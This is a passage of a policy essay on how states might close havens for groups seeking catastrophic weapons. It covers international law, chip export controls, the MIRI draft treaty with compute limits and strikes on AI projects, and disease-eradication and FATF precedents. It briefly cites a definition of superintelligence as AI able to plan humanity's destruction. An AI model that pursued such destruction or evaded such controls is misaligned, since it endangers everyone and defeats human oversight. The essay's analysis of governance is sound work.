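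To enforce the controls, Deudney would have the members change their constitutions in parallel, for example so that no leader alone could order the use of nuclear weapons. Criminal law would apply to every individual, including heads of government, who would lose part of their immunity. The members would also adopt uniform policing standards and set up courts open to anyone, with jurisdiction everywhere over matters covered by the agreement.

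The union would ideally have no more than "the most residual capacities for violence". Its members would restrain one another without creating a general enforcer, so national police would make most arrests.

Deudney also wants the union to be confederal, with explicit options for withdrawal. A right to leave strongly protects members against domination, because the majority can't keep a state in a union that the state considers oppressive. But it also seriously weakens the union's defense against havens, because a government could lawfully withdraw, stop admitting inspectors and then let a small group settle in its territory. The remaining members would have to either tolerate the haven or coerce a state that had broken no rule.

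### Hamilton on punishing governments

The American founders had lived under a union that relied on its members to carry out common decisions. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the states for men and money but could not raise either directly from citizens. States often paid late or not at all. In *Federalist* 15, Hamilton wrote that the Confederation's "great and radical vice" was making laws for governments instead of for individuals.

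He argues that a law without a penalty is only advice. A union can punish a person through the courts, but it can coerce a whole state only with an army. A union that makes rules only for governments therefore has to go to war every time it punishes a breach.

Hamilton also described how the Confederation unravelled. States that had been paying saw others fall behind, asked why they should contribute more than their share, and withdrew their support one after another. The weakest-link model predicts much the same withdrawal when members stop trusting one another to contribute.

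In *Federalist* 16, Hamilton considered what would happen if the union did use force. The offending state would seldom be the only one to have neglected its duties, and the others would have reason to join it. A large state could also win over its neighbours by claiming that the common liberty was in danger. The stronger coalition would prevail, whether or not it was upholding the law. Hamilton added that earlier confederacies had rarely tried to coerce any but their weaker members. This is close to the modern complaint about hegemonic intervention, that rules written for all states are in practice enforced against weak ones.

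Hamilton's solution was for the union to act on individuals through its own courts and officers. He expected the objection that a hostile state could obstruct these officers as easily as it had ignored Congress, and answered that actively resisting is very different from failing to comply. A state legislature can defeat a measure that depends on it by doing nothing or acting evasively, but if federal officers can carry out the measure themselves, the state has to stop them openly. Hamilton thought few state governments would dare to do this without the support of their own judges and people.

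### Serving a warrant in a haven

Suppose that a common court issues warrants for twelve people who are preparing a catastrophic weapon, and sends its own officers to arrest them.

The method works best in a permissive state, because the government can no longer plead ignorance or incapacity. When officers arrive with a warrant, it has to let them through or openly stop them, so the other members learn much more about its intentions. A warrant might even help a government that feared making the group a domestic enemy, because it could tell the group's supporters that the arrests were not its decision. The method also spares the rest of the population, who had no part in the plot but would suffer under sanctions or an invasion.

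A complicit government will probably block the officers. The breach is then beyond dispute, which may make it easier for the other members to agree on a response. But that response would again mean coercing a state, with all the dangers that Hamilton described. Deudney values armed members as a protection against tyranny, but their arms make coercion even harder. A militia that outnumbers federal soldiers sixteen to one could defeat a lawful attempt to arrest a popular group as well as a usurper.

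In an incapable state, the government may welcome the officers but be unable to help them. The officers need witnesses who dare to testify, a secure jail, and protection when they travel. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba would hardly have surrendered its headquarters to a few marshals when, in Arsenault and Bacon's judgement, Pakistan itself could no longer remove the group.

Hamilton could count on much more than this, since the American states already had working courts, sheriffs and militias. The federal whiskey tax applied to individuals, as he had wanted, but when farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted it in 1794, the federal government had to call up about 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania and three neighbouring states to enforce it.

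A modern union could borrow soldiers from its strongest members in the same way. Unless common institutions decided when those soldiers entered and left, the result would be legally authorized hegemonic intervention. A permanent force large enough to enter any haven would avoid dependence on those members, but it would also be the central power that Deudney designed the union to avoid.

### Members that can govern themselves

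Deudney's proposals would restrain power that already exists. Requiring two officials to approve an order does no good if the army obeys neither of them, and a uniform standard of policing has little effect in a district without police. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, complains of a "strange indifference to culture" in *Bounding Power* and questions its claim that modern republics no longer need virtue. The complaint is serious for the haven problem because a country can adopt an excellent constitution and still have judges who take bribes from the group they are supposed to try.

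Willingness is a similar difficulty. Takashi Inoguchi, reviewing Deudney's book for the Carnegie Council, asks how the world could reach such a union without the violence and hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid. Deudney has since suggested that states without nuclear weapons could begin by adopting some of the educational and ceremonial parts of the order among themselves, then invite and press the nuclear states to join. That could help spread a norm against nuclear weapons, but it is less promising for havens, because the governments that volunteer first are likely to be the ones that least need correcting.

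Deudney used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon might shock states into reform, but by 2016 he feared it might instead set off more arms racing and further use.

The American founders recognized that a member state might become unable to govern itself. The Constitution's Guarantee Clause promises each state a republican government and, on request, protection against domestic violence. But they wrote the clause for a union in which most members could be expected to help a failing one. A world union would include dozens of weak states from the start, and Deudney does not explain who would build the courts and police that his common law requires in each of them.

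## The case for action by the states that are able

No world authority or world union exists, and governments could not create one in time to stop a group that is about to obtain a catastrophic weapon. If the government hosting the group does nothing, the states the group threatens are the most likely to close the haven.

Suppose a government learns that a group in a neighbouring country is a few weeks from releasing an engineered pathogen. It has shared its evidence with the neighbour, asked for arrests and offered to help make them, but the neighbour has done nothing. A permanent member of the UN Security Council has vetoed any action. The government can now act without permission or wait for the epidemic. Few people would tell it to wait, and the neighbour's sovereignty seems a poor reason to. Max Huber, arbitrating the Island of Palmas dispute in 1928, held that a state's exclusive authority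 over its territory carries a duty to protect the rights of other states there. A government that neglects this duty is asking other states to respect control it doesn't exercise.

The argument gets stronger as weapons become more destructive. A country can survive an occasional truck bomb while its diplomats argue with a neighbour, but it might not survive a pandemic that kills a tenth of its people. Closing a complicit haven can also be a best-shot problem, where the most capable state's effort determines the outcome, so acting alone takes much less agreement than the alternatives.

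### A steamboat, a warship and a minefield

International law has long dealt with dangerous neighbours. In the most famous early case, the haven was in the United States. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathizers used a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply them from the New York shore. The American government was neutral but had few soldiers on the frontier. On the night of 29 December, a force from the Canadian side crossed the river in a raid that left at least one American dead. The raiders set the boat on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls.

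Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard in 1842 and claimed to have met it. Lawyers still use Webster's formula to judge whether a state may strike before an attack has begun.

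The *Alabama* claims concerned what a host government owes other states. In 1862, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* as a warship for the Confederacy, which was fighting the United States in the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government, which took so long to decide what to do that the ship escaped. It captured or destroyed more than 60 vessels. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had failed to show "due diligence", and Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate raiders.

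A state meets the standard of due diligence if it makes a reasonable effort to prevent harm, even if that effort fails. This standard is sensible for shipyards, but a state could meet it and still fail to prevent a catastrophe if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions.

The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946. The court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and that Albania must have known about the mines. It also ruled that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions. The court rejected the right of intervention that Britain claimed, partly because only the most powerful states could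 use it. The case therefore supports the duty that the argument for intervention relies on, but rejects unilateral force as the way to enforce it.

### Afghanistan and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The traditional reading covered attacks by states or by groups that a state had sent. Al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001 fit this reading poorly, because the United States did not claim that the Taliban had ordered them.

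The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later that month it required every state to deny terrorists safe haven. President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close the training camps and let Americans inspect them. The Taliban refused. When the bombing began on 7 October, the United States told the Council that the Taliban had made the attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use Afghan territory as a base. Few governments objected to the legal claim, although how much al-Qaeda needed Afghanistan is debatable.

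In 2014, the United States used a broader version of the argument to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. It told the UN that a state may defend itself on foreign soil when the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop a group from attacking. This standard covers both permissive and incapable hosts, even if they have done nothing hostile.

The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2012), in *"Unwilling or Unable"*, found that governments invoked these words without explaining how to apply them. She proposed that a threatened state should:

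- seek the host's consent or cooperation before using force on its own;
- ask the host to deal with the threat, and allow it reasonable time;
- make a reasonable assessment of the host's capacity and control in the area concerned;
- make a reasonable assessment of the measures the host proposes;
- take into account its earlier dealings with the host.

Deeks would let a state skip the request if it had strong reason to believe the host was colluding with the group or would warn it. The United States gave this kind of reason for not telling Pakistan about the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

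Governments disagree about whether the doctrine is law. In a 2016 survey by Elena Chachko and Deeks, the states endorsing it included the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Turkey, Israel and Russia. Syria, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela objected. Mexico and Brazil have since criticized it, and China told a Security Council meeting in 2021 that a state needs the host's consent. The International Court of Justice has not accepted the doctrine. In 2005, it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against rebels based in Congo because the rebels' attacks could not be attributed to the Congolese government. The court left open whether a state may respond with force to large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

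India and Pakistan have both recently acted on this reasoning. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May, India bombed sites in Pakistan, including the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba near Lahore. Its foreign secretary said that Pakistan had taken no visible action against terrorist infrastructure in the two weeks since the attack. Pakistan denied involvement, said it had offered to join a neutral investigation, and called the strikes a violation of its sovereignty. The two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, Pakistan bombed targets in Afghanistan, where it accuses the Taliban of sheltering militants who attack Pakistanis. This was much the same argument that Pakistan had rejected when India made it.

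### Withholding the chips

For AI, the threatened states may be able to act long before they need to bomb anything, because a few of them control the supply of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts trade in nuclear materials. An international agency would check whether each state was regulating its largest AI training runs. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy chips again.

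Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a state that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, by analogy with a tax haven. He expects the states that make chips to refuse to supply a haven, because it would threaten their security and undercut their own regulated companies. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control. A haven couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations would soon make them uncompetitive.

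The members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer. Belfield thinks this could start with reports from only six companies. The members would then audit the records and require hardware that can confirm a chip's location or stop it from working. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only after taking these steps.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, might antagonize China, and might seem to divide states unfairly into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not. The proposal also assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and he considers it much less compelling if that stops being true.

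The plan also deals with companies and governments more directly than with small groups. The largest training runs Belfield discusses are too expensive for almost anyone except the biggest technology firms, so a group of twelve people would use a model someone else had trained. Withholding chips could stop a haven from producing such a model, but would help much less if one were already circulating. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

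Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give more attention to small groups. They want to keep advanced AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers of high-end chips would have to apply for a government licence that identified the chips and their recipient, though sellers with a strong record of compliance might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit buyers to confirm that they still had the chips. AI companies would protect their models' weights, or trained parameters, well enough to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, and would check the identity of customers seeking dangerous scientific help. Governments would agree never to let anyone publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody could recall it afterwards.

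Several of these controls operate where the model is made, so they can work without help from the haven's government. That is a considerable advantage over asking a weak state to find the group. But the controls depend on every country with a leading AI company keeping the same rule, so one permissive government with a strong AI industry could do more damage than many failed states. Another drawback is that the definition of rogue actors puts a small pariah state in the same category as a terrorist group, whereas Belfield gives such a state a way to earn back its access to chips.

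### A treaty that allows strikes

The most detailed plan for coercing uncooperative states comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A later version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

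Both define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This danger differs from a small group misusing an ordinary model, but safety depends even more on the weakest link. As the MIRI Technical Governance Team argue, one reckless project outside the agreement could undo the sacrifices of every state inside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

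The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly four times the proposed limit.

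States would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. To reach the training limit, they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

of uninterrupted work at full speed. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to break the training limit easily. But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on one estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, the equivalent of the two-year run would take eight months after one year and nine days after four. This is why the agreement would also ban research into more efficient training.

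Coalition members would promise not to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere. States that refused to join would by default be barred from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the MIRI team expects their existing chips to wear out or become obsolete over time. The team would combine these penalties with benefits for joining, such as technical assistance and access to the coalition's computers for approved uses.

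If a state or group still appeared to be working towards superintelligence, the early draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against it. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force. They could not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for changing the government. A member that attacked would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and a council would review the action.

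The draft also addresses withdrawal, a problem that Deudney's confederal union leaves unresolved. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it if it later began a dangerous project. A right to leave on these terms gives a state little protection from the other members.

The legal basis is weaker than in 2001, when the United States was responding to an attack that had already happened. The draft relies on Article 51 to justify pre-emptive strikes, but a training run is not an armed attack, and it would rarely leave "no moment for deliberation", as Webster's test requires. Members could agree not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that agreement would not bind a state that never signed.

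### From refusing to sell to using force

The table ranks the means from the mildest to the most violent.

| Means | What it needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chip-making equipment | Cooperation among a few supplier countries | Smuggled chips; models already in circulation |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | A host that depends on trade and travel | Isolated governments; hosts that can't control the group |
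| Disabling chips remotely | Controls installed in the chips | Older chips; owners who get round the controls |
| Sabotage by hackers or insiders | Detailed knowledge of the project | Copies of the model kept elsewhere |
| Seizing or bombing hardware | A known location and a willingness to risk war | Small or hidden equipment; harm to bystanders |
| Invasion | Troops, and a plan for governing afterwards | Long occupation; many deaths |

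Refusing to sell is the easiest of these to defend, because a state normally has no duty to supply others. Disabling chips that another country has already bought is more intrusive, even though nobody crosses a border. Sabotage and anything more forceful cause damage on another state's territory, so the acting state needs to justify them as self-defence or something like it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar escalation, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres. They designed it mainly for great powers that want to stop one another from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They doubt that deterrence would work as well on rogue actors, who are less predictable, so they concentrate on denying them the means. They also think states will break AI treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.

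None of the means in the table works well for finding a few people with a laptop and a rented laboratory. Most put pressure on governments or destroy large facilities. Even an invading army would need local informants to find them.

### What governments have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to slow China's military and technological progress. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most countries and rewarded those that met American security conditions. This was the closest any government had come to Belfield's proposal. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip more powerful than the rules had allowed, to approved customers in China. Belfield had expected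 support for the controls to last for the foreseeable future because both American parties backed them.

The proposals also differ on China. Belfield thinks a group of American allies is more likely to succeed without China, while Scher and colleagues consider Chinese participation essential. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that any agreement would bind illiberal governments. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that no country would give foreigners the access to models and code that monitoring requires. They want the United States to stay ahead in AI instead. An American lead might help against China, but it would not stop a small group in a haven from using a model that is already available.

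Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. A channel for incidents could help stop one country from mistaking an accident or a criminal attack for an act of war. But it falls far short of a joint commitment to keep chips out of other countries, let alone to bomb their data centres.

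### The accuser as judge

A state that acts on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine decides for itself whether the threat is real, whether the host has done enough and how much force to use, and it may be wrong about all three. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that inspectors afterwards could not find. The legal argument for that war was different, but the two governments relied on the same kind of secret intelligence that an attack on an AI haven would require.

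Catastrophic weapons make the problem worse. Suppose that a raid would kill 5,000 people, while a real plot would have a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Ignoring a real plot would then cost a million lives on average. If the government counts only these deaths, it should attack whenever the probability that the plot is real exceeds

5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5%.

It could therefore justify acting on suspicions that are false 199 times out of 200. The danger is so great that the case for intervention is strong even with very little evidence. A fuller calculation would include the risk of a wider war and the likelihood that other states would follow the precedent, but the government planning the raid has reasons to underestimate both.

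Defenders can reply that the law usually judges self-defence afterwards. A person under attack may fight back without waiting for a court, and then has to explain what happened. Other governments can use Deeks's tests to check such things as whether the attacking state asked the host state for help and how long it waited. The public statement in MIRI's early draft would serve a similar purpose.

This is a good reply if the reviewers are independent. The early draft proposed a council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, which would decide most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues replaced it with a council that initially contains only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. They also concede that no agreement can prevent a member from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.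 The new council may be a more realistic proposal for the two countries to sign, but the change removes the only body that could rule against them.

### Rules for the weak

Three of the pilots in the September 2001 attacks had belonged to an al-Qaeda cell in Hamburg, but nobody suggested bombing the city. Germany would have passed Deeks's tests, because it had working police and was willing to use them once it understood the threat. Even if it had failed, its wealth, its alliances and its importance to the United States would have protected it.

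A capable state that refuses to cooperate is a harder case. The well-run democracy in Bostrom's example, which rejects surveillance because it values privacy, might be more dangerous than any failed state. If it had nuclear weapons, other countries would probably protest and then accept the risk. The early MIRI draft formally allows action against both members and non-members, but it is hard to imagine anyone bombing an American or Chinese data centre to enforce it, so in practice enforcement would mean dominant powers intervening in weaker states.

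The history isn't entirely one-sided. Britain was the leading naval power when it paid compensation for the *Alabama*, and the United States was the negligent host in the *Caroline* affair. But arbitration worked in the *Alabama* case because both governments wanted to settle, and a state is much less likely to want that when it believes its security depends on the technology in dispute.

Defenders may also say that unequal enforcement is better than none, since closing five of ten havens will make some plots fail. Closing those five achieves much less if groups can move to the remaining havens, perhaps in a state that nobody dares to attack.

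### Driving the danger underground

A state that fears attack has a reason to hide what it is doing. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The MIRI team cite the sabotage of Iran's programme and the sanctions on North Korea as examples of how states might treat a country that defies an AI agreement. The sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

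With AI, states could react the same way before any attack. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some outside the monitoring system. He thinks other states could manage a few uncooperative ones through pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states had enough untracked hardware. Leaders might also lack the resolve to attack, although he expects that those worried enough to restrain their own companies would be worried enough to enforce the ban abroad.

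Force sometimes works. Israel destroyed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared ones easily. These points support threats against a government building a large facility, but they are much less reassuring about a model that fits on a few chips. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. An air strike could destroy the computers in one building while the group kept a copy of the model somewhere else.

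Threats work by changing what a government wants to do. A complicit government might expel a group to avoid an invasion, and a permissive one might decide that tolerating the group is no longer worth the consequences. An incapable government may already want the group gone. Sanctions would leave it with less money for police, and even a successful raid would not make its police better able to deal with the next group.

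## The case for building capacity, and what it has achieved

A government that wants to close a haven but can't may need money, equipment and trained staff more than warnings. Other states have a selfish reason to provide that help, because in a weakest-link problem a rich state may gain more safety by spending its next dollar in the weakest state than at home.

### Why a rich state might pay

Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, analyse this reasoning with a model of one rich and one poor country. Each country's welfare u depends on its private consumption c and a shared good G:

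u = c^(1−α) × G^α

G is the smaller of the two countries' contributions, and α is the largest share of its wealth that a country wants to spend on the good.

Suppose α is one third, the rich country has 108 and the poor one has 12. The poor country will contribute at most 4, so the rich country also contributes 4 and consumes the other 104. If the rich country first gives away 18, the poor country has 30 and contributes 10. The rich country matches that and has 80 left to consume. Its consumption falls by almost a quarter, but the shared good is two and a half times as large, so the rich country's welfare rises by about 14%. In this model, a rich donor does best by giving enough money to raise the poor country's share of their combined wealth to α/(1 + α), which is a quarter here. If the poor country already has that share, the donor gains nothing by giving.

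The poor country spends only 6 of the 18 on the shared good and consumes the rest. A donor that dislikes this can give in kind, by sending vaccinators or inspectors instead of money. By the same equations, the rich country would then supply 18 units of the good in the poor country and another 18 at home. G rises to 18, and the donor does better than it would by giving money. The poor country also gains, though it would have preferred the money. It stops contributing its own 4 because foreigners are doing the work. This could be a problem if they leave.

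*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) had already compared the two kinds of aid. According to Lei and colleagues, it showed that money can be better for both countries if both produce the good equally efficiently. A country without laboratories or trained inspectors is unlikely to meet that condition.

Lei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 140 students in New Zealand played 30 rounds in pairs. Each pair had 10 units of play money per round, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The researchers chose payoffs for which the theory predicted the same result from aid in money and aid in kind. But money worked better when the gap in wealth was small, and aid in kind worked better when it was large. The players generally provided too little of the good under both. An experiment on students playing for about 20 New Zealand dollars each is weak evidence about governments,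 but the result gives some support for sending teams to the poorest countries.

The model has only one donor. With several donors, each can wait for another to pay, because whoever strengthens the weak state protects them all. Donors therefore have a reason to free ride, which states do not have in the pure weakest-link game. A rich state can also spend the money on protecting itself, as Brooks's nervous islander does.

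Donors also may not know which of many weak states is the weakest. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study a game in which contributors don't know one another's costs, and find that everybody benefits if even one contributor's costs are likely to be lower. So helping one weak state can be worthwhile even if another might turn out to be just as weak.

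### The last outbreak of smallpox

The most successful programme of this kind ended smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last case in Asia occurred in Bangladesh in October 1975. According to the American public-health agency CDC, investigators then found the disease only in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. Somalia had an outbreak in Mogadishu in September 1976 and an emergency programme in May 1977, according to the chapter *Somalia and Djibouti* in the WHO's history of the campaign.

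In an account published by Global Health Chronicles, a member of the outside team recalls that the Somali authorities had tried to hide the spread of smallpox. Searching intensively and with help from the public, searchers soon found it in many parts of southern and central Somalia. The teams isolated patients, traced their contacts, and vaccinated around each outbreak. Countries in eastern Africa reported 3,234 cases between 1 January and 6 December 1977.

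The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook in the port of Merca. *The world's last endemic case of smallpox* (Deria, Jezek and colleagues, 1980) reports that he had spent no more than 15 minutes with two patients, and that the searchers tracing their contacts missed him. Health workers discovered his illness 19 days later, on 31 October, and isolated him. They then traced and watched his contacts (161 by Deria and colleagues' count, 211 by CDC's), none of whom fell ill.

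Smallpox was well suited to this method. It had no animal host, one dose of vaccine protected people for years, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognize from a picture. A foreign doctor could check an official's claim that a district was free of smallpox by going from house to house. Nobody had to reform the Somali courts or army first, and the work continued after Somalia went to war with Ethiopia in July 1977.

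The campaign also supports the economic argument. It cost about $300 million worldwide between 1967 and 1979, and foreign donors paid roughly a third. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both donated large amounts of vaccine. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but still had to vaccinate against imported cases, so they recovered their money quickly once they could stop vaccinating.

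Even so, a good programme overlooked a man who had shared a vehicle with two patients. It could recover from the mistake because he infected nobody and his illness was easy to recognize. Authorities who overlooked a group with a catastrophic weapon might not be able to correct their mistake in time.

### Why polio survives

Maalin later campaigned for polio vaccination in Somalia, according to The World (2013), an American radio programme. The polio campaign has been longer and more expensive than the smallpox one. When it began in 1988, polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year in some 125 countries. Donors have since spent more than $20 billion, and wild poliovirus now circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Those two countries recorded 5 cases in 2021, 99 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

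Polio is harder to find than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 99 cases in 2024 suggest roughly 20,000 infections. Children also need several doses of the oral vaccine, so vaccinators have to return repeatedly to the same houses. Laboratories can detect the virus in sewage, but they can't tell from a sample which child is carrying it.

The larger obstacle is access. In 2012, militant commanders in Pakistan's tribal areas banned vaccination in protest against American drone strikes. A year earlier, the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign to look for Osama bin Laden, which gave some truth to the rumour that vaccinators were spies. Militants have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards in Pakistan since the 1990s. The country recorded 306 polio cases in 2014. That summer the army took back much of North Waziristan, and many families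 fled to places where vaccinators could reach them. By 2017 the annual total had fallen to 8, though it later rose again.

In Afghanistan, the Taliban banned door-to-door vaccination in areas they controlled in 2018. They allowed national campaigns after taking power in 2021, but stopped door-to-door work in 2024. Vaccinators then had to use mosques and other central sites, where they reach fewer children. The money, vaccine and trained staff are available, but donors can't overcome a government's refusal to allow door-to-door vaccination by spending more.

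The polio campaign is a great success by most standards, since it has prevented millions of cases of paralysis. But as long as the virus survives in two countries, every other country has to keep vaccinating.

### Weapons laws on paper

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closest to a universal promise to stop small groups from acquiring catastrophic weapons. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. It is binding on every UN member. States must:

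- refuse any support to non-state actors trying to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws against such activities, including financing or assisting them;
- account for and protect dangerous materials, guard their borders against smuggling, and control exports.

A committee of the Council's members collects national reports and records each state's measures in a standard table. The committee has little money for projects, so it mainly passes states' requests for help to governments and organizations that have offered assistance. A state might ask for help with drafting a biological weapons law, training customs officers or securing a laboratory, but it has no guarantee that anyone will accept. In 2022, the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

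By then, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least a first report. That participation is impressive but a poor measure of safety, because the committee doesn't inspect laboratories or borders, and its tables mostly record laws and procedures. A country can ban the theft of pathogens and still keep them in a freezer that anyone in the building can open. The resolution also calls for "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either term, so a willing government may not know when it has done enough.

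### Grading one another's banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes closer to measuring results. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it added terrorist financing to its mandate in 2001. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

Officials and experts from other members, or from one of nine regional bodies, evaluate each country. They review its laws, then visit for about two weeks to interview police, prosecutors, regulators and banks. They grade the laws against 40 recommendations. Since 2013, they have also graded 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict people who finance terrorists. The other members debate the report before adopting it.

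A country with serious weaknesses may have to agree to a plan with deadlines, and the FATF keeps it on a public "grey list" until it completes the plan. Banks often treat customers from a grey-listed country as riskier, although the listing isn't a legal sanction. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Poor governments can get technical help with the reforms from the IMF and other donors.

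The pressure has changed many laws. The FATF reported in 2022 that countries' compliance with its 40 recommendations had reached 76%, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing through private businesses. Laws can change faster than enforcement, because it takes years to train investigators who can follow money through several companies. Afghanistan left the grey list in 2017, four years before its government collapsed, and Burkina Faso left in October 2025, when jihadist groups controlled or contested much of the country.

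Pakistan shows how this pressure can affect a government that protects a group. The FATF grey-listed it in 2018 and eventually set it 34 tasks. In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, of terrorist financing. In 2022, another court convicted Sajid Mir, whom India and the United States accuse of directing the Mumbai attacks. Pakistani officials had reportedly claimed he was dead. Pakistan left the list that October. The threat to its finances seems to have brought about convictions that years of friendly assistance had not. But India still regarded Lashkar-e-Tayyiba's headquarters as active enough to bomb in 2025, so the convictions may have been a smaller concession than they appeared.

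### Twenty years in Afghanistan

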